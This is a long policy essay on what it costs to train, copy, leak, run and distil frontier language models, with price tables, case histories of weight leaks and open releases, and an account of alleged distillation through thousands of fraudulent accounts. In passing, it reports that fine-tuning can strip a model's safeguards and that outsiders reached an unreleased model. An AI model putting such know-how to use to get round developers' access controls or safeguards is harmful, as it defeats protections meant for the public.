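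The $2 price looks low by late 2026. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). List prices are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives November medians of $3.92 for an H100 and $7.99 for the newer B200, which does about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second.

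| Chip and price for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP a second at $2.00 | 40% | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100 at $2.35, contract price in March 2026 | 40% | 70 million | $165 million |
| H100 at $2.74, transactions in October 2026 | 40% | 70 million | $192 million |
| H100 at $3.92, list price in November 2026 | 40% | 70 million | $275 million |
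| B200 at $7.99, list price in November 2026 | 40% | 31 million | $247 million |
| H800 at $1.50, the cheap end of Denain and Wu's ranges | 35% | 80 million | $120 million |
| H800 at $3.00, the dear end of Denain and Wu's ranges | 15% | 187 million | $562 million |

The cost is proportional to the price of chip time and inversely proportional to chip speed and utilisation, so a team that keeps its chips half as busy pays twice as much. Few frontier developers pay list price, because they sign long contracts or use their own data centres. A training run of 10^26 operations today therefore likely costs about $150 million to $300 million, unless the team is inexperienced and wastes much of its chip time.

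The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which costs nearly $700 million on the $2 assumptions. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's own cost estimates, which count electricity and wear on the hardware instead of rent, and finds that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year. Meanwhile, it is getting cheaper to reach any fixed level of ability, such as that of last year's best model.

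### The rest of the bill

DeepSeek drew wide attention by reporting a much lower cost. Its engineers reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that this was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the published size and token count of DeepSeek's model and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. That is close to the figure DeepSeek reported, which some people had doubted. Llama 3.1 405B, a similar or slightly weaker model, needed eleven times as many hours, so DeepSeek's engineers saved a lot of computing time.

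The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final training run. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" states that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost more than a billion dollars, around two hundred times as much. The company went on using those servers for other models, so their full cost can't be attributed to DeepSeek-V3. But a newcomer would need access to a similar cluster before it could spend $5.576 million on the final run.

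Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over about a year, Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs, and MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs. The rest went on smaller-scale experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. If the $139 million run were a tenth of its developer's research compute, the total would be about $1.4 billion.

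Developers also have to pay staff. Epoch AI, relying on press reports of Anthropic's projections, estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves about $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Spending has grown quickly since then, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though much of that must have gone on serving customers.

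Someone who rebuilds a model probably doesn't have to pay for all this again. A follower can read the papers, hear the rumours, and skip the ideas that failed, and Denain and Wu point out that this should push a larger share of a follower's compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction and Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't, but the question remains open because the data cover only three companies and have wide error bars. The cost of reproducing a frontier model lies somewhere between the cost of the final run and that of the whole programme. At $2 an hour, MiniMax's entire spending on research compute for a year would have paid for about one run of 10^26 FLOP, with nothing left to test beforehand whether it would work.

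### What developers keep to themselves

How much work a follower can skip depends on what the leaders publish. DeepSeek published more than most, but not its training data. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, Chinese open-weight developers usually withhold their training data, their training code, and the programs that clean and filter the data.

Two teams can start from the same copy of the web and end up with quite different models, depending on what each filters out and in what proportions it mixes code, mathematics and ordinary prose. Post-training also relies on unpublished material, including example answers, practice problems and the rules for scoring them. Rebuilding a model takes engineering skill as well, such as keeping thousands of chips in step for weeks and noticing early that a run is going wrong. DeepSeek's engineers reported that they never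 had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and resume from there, as other teams have had to do.

Developers also learn from experiments that outsiders never see. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens otherwise. xAI trained it on more data than any model before it, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had found. If they are right, even a company with one of the largest clusters in the world could not reach the frontier through spending alone.

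Developers of closed-weight models disclose still less, and often omit even the model's size. Epoch AI has to estimate the training compute of many of these models from their benchmark scores. When it tests this method on models whose compute it knows, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Someone trying to copy such a model does not know how much computation to plan for.

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for the most capable models. ChinaTalk reports that the draft covers unpublished source code, saved intermediate versions and training techniques as well as weights, so Chinese officials evidently think the open-weight companies' unreleased work still has plenty of value.

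### Models with nothing held back

A few organisations publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with the training data, code, intermediate versions and training logs. In March 2025 it released OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion weights and was trained on about six trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took a little over 10^24 FLOP. The institute reported that it was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. Neither of those two was a frontier model by then, and the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was two years old.

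Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, along with its data and code. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 Nvidia H200 chips for a total of about six million chip-hours. The training took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP and would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developers reported that Apertus scored close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

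Public institutions can train respectable models and publish how they did it. But Apertus used about a sixteenth of the compute of a 10^26-operation training run and about an eightieth of Grok 4's.

### A short recipe and a long computation

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a definition that makes this difference from a cipher precise. The *logical depth* of a string of digits is the running time of the fastest computer program that prints it, counting only programs at most *s* bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance *s* keeps the measure from being distorted when the shortest program is unusually slow.

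A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because the shortest program just contains the digits and copies them out. A deep string has a short description, but computing the string from it takes a long time. Tables of perfect play for chess endgames are an example. The rules of chess fit on a page or two and determine every entry, but researchers in Moscow needed months on a supercomputer to work out the endgames with up to seven pieces. The tables are purely mathematical, yet somebody with only the rules would have to repeat those months of work to get them. Bennett thought that the value of a message often lay in work like this, which the sender has done and the receiver doesn't have to repeat.

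By this measure a cipher is shallow, because turning the description of AES into working code takes about a day of typing. The depth of trained weights may depend on whether the training data counts as part of their description. The data for OLMo 2 32B takes up hundreds of times as much space as the finished weights, so if it counts, the shortest self-contained description may simply be the weights file, which would make the weights shallow. The definition fits better if one treats the data as something both sides already have, as readers of the OLMo documentation do. The code and the starting numbers then fit in a small file, and the known way to get from there to the weights takes 10^24 operations, which makes the weights look very deep.

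The word "known" matters because nobody has proved that no quicker way exists. Rebuilding a model also doesn't require the same weights, only weights that work about as well, whereas the chess tables have only one correct version. Engineers keep finding ways to get such weights with less computation, so a model's depth is an estimate that can fall.

### Who has done it

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. They come from twelve developers, though critics of controls say that "anyone" can rebuild what is only mathematics. Seven of the developers are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the other two are Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models met the threshold, so the number of developers may have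 been somewhat higher.

The list has two developers at or above 10^26 FLOP. The first was xAI, with Grok-3 in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The list puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but marks the estimate as speculative, and the actual amount may be half that or less. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 by anyone's estimate, and the largest were near 2 × 10^25.

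The number of organisations that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP has certainly risen since mid-2025. Few companies publish figures, but the size of their computing fleets gives some idea. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. If OpenAI could have used its whole fleet for one run, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP in less than two days, while the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need almost four years. A fair guess is that between five and ten organisations have trained at this scale as of late 2026, most of them American.

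Many more organisations could afford the $139 million, which is a modest sum for a large bank or a medium-sized government. One reason they haven't done it is that chips are scarce. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and a 10^26 run needs tens of thousands. DeepSeek's chief executive, whom *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Organisations also lack the unpublished experience, and perhaps most have no need to build a model, since they can rent a better one than they could build.

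### Whether delay is worth having

The obvious objection is that cost is the only barrier to rebuilding a frontier model, and costs change. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues from DeepSeek-V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop a country from improving its models. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Someone who wants one dangerous ability may need only a smaller model with the right training. On this view, a government that guards weights only delays others from getting the same capabilities.

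That is true, but it is an objection only to controls meant to keep the ability away from everyone permanently. A government might reasonably want just a year's delay. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, limiting it to a few supervised organisations for a year gives them time to repair the flaws before criminals get an equivalent tool. The delay is much less useful when there is nothing to repair, as with instructions for a weapon that has no countermeasure, or when nobody uses the time.

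The time and money required also depend on the rival. A well-funded laboratory with its own cluster and an experienced team might need several months to train an equivalent model, and longer if it has to learn the recipe first. More money shortens training only up to a point, because the adjustments to the weights have to happen in order. The longest runs are also getting longer, and Epoch AI projects that they will take about nine months by around 2027. A criminal group with a few million dollars could not afford a 10^26-operation run at current prices, and would have to wait for the cost to fall or obtain someone else's weights.

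## What changes when weights leak or are published

A group that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still use one if it obtains the weights. The developer has already paid for the training, so anyone else only has to copy a file. The copy also behaves exactly like the original, which a retrained model would not.

### How long a copy takes

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At one byte each, 2 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) a second can send them in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A home connection a tenth as fast takes almost two days.

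Developers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format for training. Moonshot AI stored most of the weights in about four bits each. According to NVIDIA's description of the model, Moonshot trained K3 during post-training to tolerate the rounding. AMD (2026) gives the size of the published file as 1.56 terabytes, or 0.56 bytes per parameter. The file fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about three and a half hours to send at a gigabit per second.

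### LLaMA, Mistral and Mythos

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, under a non-commercial licence. In early March, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also sends pieces of it to others, so a company has no central server to shut down. Copies spread quickly even when files are large. If everyone who held a 2-terabyte file passed on one full copy every 4.4 hours, one copy would become more than a thousand in two days.

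Meta tried to get the files removed by sending the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright complaint about one user's upload, and that user's page went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, cautioned people against uploading the weights. But 4chan users already claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines, and Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it however they wished. Meta kept sharing its research, and that July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

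LLaMA was cheap to train by today's standards. Vice reported that the largest version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the rule of six means about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $760,000 on current chips, though it cost more on the chips of 2023. Many companies could have paid that, so the leak mostly saved them time and trouble. Leaked weights from a 10^26-operation run would save outsiders more than a hundred million dollars, plus the cost of finding out how to do it.

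The French company Mistral lost control of a model around 28 January 2024, when someone calling himself Miqu Dev posted its weights on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored surprisingly well. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral made by retraining Llama 2.

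The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which recipient a file came from. This may identify the leaker, but it doesn't bring the file back. Mensch seems not to have tried to get it back. He commented under the post that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. He could be relaxed about an old model, but the public had nothing much better. In the first community tests, according to The Decoder, the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most measures.

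Mistral's weights leaked through a customer, and LLaMA's leaked after Meta had begun sending them to outside researchers, so neither leak seems to have required a break-in. A company that sells only hosted access does not risk a customer leaking the weights, though it still has to protect them on its own computers.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported in April that outsiders had gained access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, apparently by guessing where it was located. Despite the word "leaked", the report describes unauthorised access and does not mention anyone copying the weights. This matters because Anthropic could lock out an intruder who was sending requests to its computers, but could do nothing about a copy on someone else's. No developer appears to have confirmed a leak or theft of a major closed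 model's weights in 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence that none occurred, since a competent thief would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights deliberately and on a schedule. In mid-July 2026 the company announced the model, began selling hosted access, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) showed a countdown to the release, and 230 people had signed up to be notified. Until the countdown ended, K3 was in practice a closed-weight model, and Moonshot could still decide not to publish the weights.

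Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on the promised day. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently. AMD posted instructions for its own chips the same day. A day later, the cloud company Hyperstack had K3 answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. According to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026), Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had said he wanted to win users by being more open than his American competitors.

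K3 scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder also reports that an independent British test found its hacking abilities far behind those of frontier models. Moonshot had therefore not publicly released the most worrying abilities of the time, but the release shows how little time anyone would have to react if a developer did.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A licence like this constrains large firms that have something to lose in court, but does little about an anonymous downloader.

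Like most Chinese open-weight developers, Moonshot did not publish its training data. If every copy of K3 disappeared, anyone working from the technical report would still need to do a very large training run to replace it.

### Hardware for running the model

A cipher runs on almost any device, including phones and bank cards, but a large model needs expensive chips, mainly because of the memory it takes up. K3 uses only about 103 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 could do in a fifth of a second at its peak speed. But different tokens use different weights, so all the weights have to stay in the chips' memory.

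vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a widely used program that runs models, estimated just before the release that K3 would need at least 1,680 gigabytes. That is too much for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which together have 1,128 gigabytes, so the instructions call for two such servers. AMD fitted K3 onto a single server with eight of its newer MI355X chips. Each held about 191 of its 288 gigabytes in weights and needed another 14 or so for a conversation a million tokens long.

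An H200 is an H100 with more memory, so the rents below are based on an hourly price between those of an H100 ($2.74) and a B200 ($7.99). For smaller models, the developer quochuydev lists the memory needs of an earlier trillion-weight Moonshot model in *Kimi K2.5*. This is a personal page, so the sizes are approximate.

| Model and format | Memory | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights, as published | 1,680 GB | 16 H200s | $44 to $128 |
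| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each | about 1,090 GB | 8 H200s | $22 to $64 |
| Kimi K2.5, about 1.8 bits per weight | about 250 GB | one Apple desktop with 256 GB of memory | none, once bought |

Renting sixteen chips would cost a few hundred dollars for one evening, or between about $380,000 and $1.1 million for a year. A setup of this size is the minimum and serves few users at a time. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a commercial service, according to the hosting company Northflank.

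Most people will never do any of this, because they can pay a host instead. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on release day, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A two-page summary of a long report costs about 30 cents. But a host's customers are again relying on a provider, which has to obey the law where it operates.

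People who don't want to rely on a provider can run a worse and slower model themselves. The compression in the last row of the table stores each weight in fewer than two bits, which loses some accuracy. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, estimates that a trillion-weight model compressed about that much would produce roughly 7 tokens a second on a home-built machine with four older gaming cards. A person can comfortably read along at that speed, but an automated program that needed 100,000 tokens for a task would take about four hours.

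The memory needed to run a large model is a barrier, but a much lower one than training. A criminal group with a few million dollars could not pay for a 10^26-operation training run, but it could run K3 for years.

### What the holder can change

Anyone can also edit a cipher, but people seldom have a reason to. A modified AES can't exchange messages with ordinary AES and is probably weaker, since no expert has tested the change. People usually modify a model to make it more useful to them. For example, a hospital can train it further on medical records, or a company can train it on its own code.

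This further training is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than training from scratch. A lighter form leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The cloud company Spheron estimates that this takes about one and a half times as much memory as running the model, while adjusting every weight takes about four times as much. For K3, that would mean three servers of eight H200s for the lighter form and six for adjusting every weight. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into a model, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

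People who have a model's weights are limited in what they can do with them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts this with what people feared around 2016, when OpenAI planned to share its work and AI seemed to depend on clever algorithms that might leak. The fear was that anyone with the algorithm could become a leading laboratory. Today's downloaders can use a model "but not improve upon it", because the next big improvement takes another large training run. This is a bit too strong, since Mistral did build a better model from Llama 2, though by Mensch's account it did so once it had access to its entire cluster.

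### How published weights age

Ciphers become less secure as attackers improve, as happened to 40-bit encryption in the 1990s. Users could switch to longer keys, but messages already encrypted with 40-bit keys stayed exposed.

Published models become outdated mostly in comparison with newer ones. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and hardly anyone today would choose the LLaMA of 2023, but it can still do everything it could do then. If it had been able to give useful help with a chemical weapon, it could still do so today, on cheaper hardware. The danger from a model that can exploit software flaws may fade, however, as defenders repair them. So it makes little sense to assume that an old published model is harmless because of its age, or that it will be dangerous forever.

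Once a model's weights are published, its developer cannot update the copies other people have downloaded. If somebody discovers a serious problem in a hosted model, the provider can replace it for every customer that afternoon. The developer of a published model can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch, and those who find the problem useful will keep the old version.

### Encryption or centrifuges

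Gomes compares weights with two things governments have tried to control, encryption and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors and bombs. He concludes that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" because weights and encryption code are both digital files that people can copy instantly, whereas export controls work reasonably well on physical, traceable goods. He therefore wants governments to shift their attention from weights to chips.

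| | Published cipher | Published weights | Centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Seconds, or about a day to rewrite from the description | Hours for the largest models | Needs a factory and precision parts |
| Recall | Impossible | Impossible | Inspectors can find and remove it |
| Running | Any phone or computer | One or two servers for the largest models | Needs many machines, a plant and uranium |
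| Changing | Easy but rarely useful | Cheap and often useful | Needs skilled engineers |
| Ageing | Protects less as attackers improve | Falls behind newer models but keeps its abilities | Wears out |

He is right about copying and recall, which determine whether a government can stop a file from spreading. In both respects, published weights are almost indistinguishable from a published cipher. If anything, leaked weights are harder to recover from than a leaked key. Someone whose key leaks can issue a new one and keep using the same cipher, but a developer whose weights leak has no equivalent of a new key.

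The need for hardware gives weights something in common with centrifuges, and Gomes relies on it when he proposes governing chips. His proposal works better for training models than for running them, because tens of thousands of chips in one data centre are much harder to hide than one or two servers. Gomes notes that people already run compressed models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies can't monitor them. He also concedes that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially when a model has extreme capabilities.

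Gomes attributes the failure of the 1990s encryption controls to the ease of copying code. That was certainly part of it, but foreigners also wrote their own programs, which would have existed even if no American program had ever left the country. Most people can't build frontier weights themselves and can get them only by copying. This makes little difference to Gomes's claim, which he limits to open-weight models. But the claim depends on a copy being available, so it doesn't extend to models that nobody outside the company has a copy of.

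A government could not get K3 back from everyone who has downloaded it, so the slogan that nobody can ban mathematics is at its strongest for published weights. But this difficulty comes from how easily files can be copied, and it applies equally to films. A studio may spend $200 million on a film that ends up as a 5-gigabyte file, which takes 40 seconds to send at a gigabit a second. The studio can't recall that file once it is on BitTorrent, even though a film isn't mathematics.

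Mathematics that nobody has copied can stay secret for a while, as GCHQ's version of RSA did. A film still in the studio's vault is also safe from piracy, and the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appear to be in the same position so far.

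## How distillation copies ability without copying weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret still sells its model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers, a process engineers call distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The two can differ in size and design, and the student ends up with different weights that do some of the same things.

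Cryptographers design ciphers to prevent this kind of copying. Someone could feed millions of messages to a device that holds an AES key, collect the encrypted results, and still have no useful way to predict how it would encrypt the next message. People pay for a language model's answers because the answers show how to do something, which also makes them good training material.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

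In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained small models to imitate large ones. They had the teacher on their own computers, so they could see the score it gave to every possible answer. Suppose that after "the cat sat on the" a teacher gives "mat" a score of 6, "sofa" 4 and "moon" 0. Their method then works like this:

1. Turn the scores s into probabilities p with the formula p_k = e^(s_k/T) ÷ Σ_j e^(s_j/T). At T = 1 they are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. Raising T, the temperature, to 2 flattens them to 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so that the unlikely words count for more.
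2. Turn the student's scores into probabilities q in the same way, at the same temperature.
3. Measure the mismatch as −Σ p_k ln q_k, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.
4. Average this with the ordinary training error on the correct word, giving each a weight (here a and 1 − a): loss = a × T² × (−Σ p_k ln q_k) + (1 − a) × (−ln q_correct). The second term uses the student's probabilities at T = 1.
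5. Adjust the student's weights to lower this loss, as in ordinary training.

The factor T² offsets the effect of a high temperature, which scales the corrections from the first term by roughly 1/T². Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the student starts with equal scores for all three words, and each score moves by its full slope, as the single weight did in the earlier example. Ordinary training on the correct word pushes "mat" up by 0.67 and pushes "sofa" and "moon" down by 0.33 each, as if they were equally bad answers. Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes "mat" up by 0.74, "sofa" down by 0.15 and "moon" down by 0.60, so the student learns from this one sentence that cats are much more likely to sit on sofas than on the moon. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains the benefit in the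 same way for images, where high probabilities for several labels show that the picture is a borderline case.

### Learning from text alone

A customer of a hosted model usually gets only the text it generates. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model, writes that the original distillation method is impossible through an API because the provider doesn't expose the information it requires. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better term for today's practice.

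Someone with only the text collects prompts x and the teacher's answers y, and then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable:

loss = −[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Each term in the loss is the student's error on one token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a short answer, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. Developers use the same calculation when they train models on web pages.

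The student's training data no longer shows that "sofa" was the teacher's second most likely word. In principle, one could recover this by asking the teacher the same question a thousand times and getting "mat" about 879 times, "sofa" 119 times and "moon" twice. But long answers to the same question usually diverge after a few words, so most contexts appear in the data only once.

Long answers show the order in which the teacher does things, which the bare result does not. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much this helps by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student's score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4%. On the harder MATH set, the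 student scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions, compared with 11% after training on questions and final answers alone.

A model that scores below 1% on school arithmetic is probably not writing its answers in the format the test expects, so part of the gain may come from learning that format. The small gain on MATH is more sobering, because it shows that worked solutions did little for a student model too weak to follow them.

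Neither method transfers abilities that the prompts don't exercise. Lambert says in a later post that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic said that MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

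All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company said it had high confidence in each attribution and had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, but it described this evidence without publishing it. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and cited the campaigns as a reason for tighter chip export controls, which it already supported.

Other American companies made similar claims that month. In a letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

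The accused companies have said little on the record. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment outside business hours for a story that The Straits Times ran as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the online reaction notably sceptical. Commentators recalled that Anthropic had settled a lawsuit for $1.5 billion over claims that it had downloaded authors' books from pirate libraries. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuit against the three companies.

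### What the answers would have cost

If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, they would cost $480,000. Lambert guesses that the exchanges were much longer, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which would raise the cost to between $2.4 million and $6 million.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after | Cost at 2,000 tokens each | Cost at 25,000 tokens each |
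|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | $4,500 | $56,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | $102,000 | $1.3 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | $390,000 | $4.9 million |

The lower total is about a third of one per cent of the $139 million cost of a 10^26-operation training run. Training on the answers is also cheap. By the rule of six, training a model with 37 billion active weights on 32 billion tokens once takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $10,000 of chip time at $2 an hour.

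These sums leave out the cost of training the student beforehand. DeepSeek-V3 learned its languages, facts and programming from about 460 times as much text. Without such a base, a student would be in the same position as the small Llama model on the MATH problems. A student with a good base can need little teacher data. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples from them. Their student was Qwen2.5-72B, on which Alibaba had already done the expensive training.

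The student also needs compute for reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that most of the computing in this stage goes to generating the student's own attempts at problems, which another model's attempts can't replace. In about a year, MiniMax spent roughly 360 times as much on research compute as its Claude answers would have cost at the lower estimate.

### How close a student gets

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with smaller models it had trained on R1's worked solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

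| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A student with a fifth of R1's active weights scored less than five points below R1 on MATH, but 22 points below it on GPQA, which requires more factual knowledge. MATH scores alone therefore understate how much of a large model's advantage remains after distillation. DeepSeek's engineers could also read R1's full reasoning. OpenAI does not show its models' full reasoning by default, and Google has begun to hide Gemini's, so outsiders who distil those models usually have less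 of the reasoning to train on.

Epoch AI also looked for evidence across broader sets of tests, but called what it found "shoddy". The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. OpenAI distilled GPT-5-mini from GPT-5, a much larger model, and human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Small models like this do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge, though. From this evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times, which is about the gap between the Chinese companies and the leading American ones.

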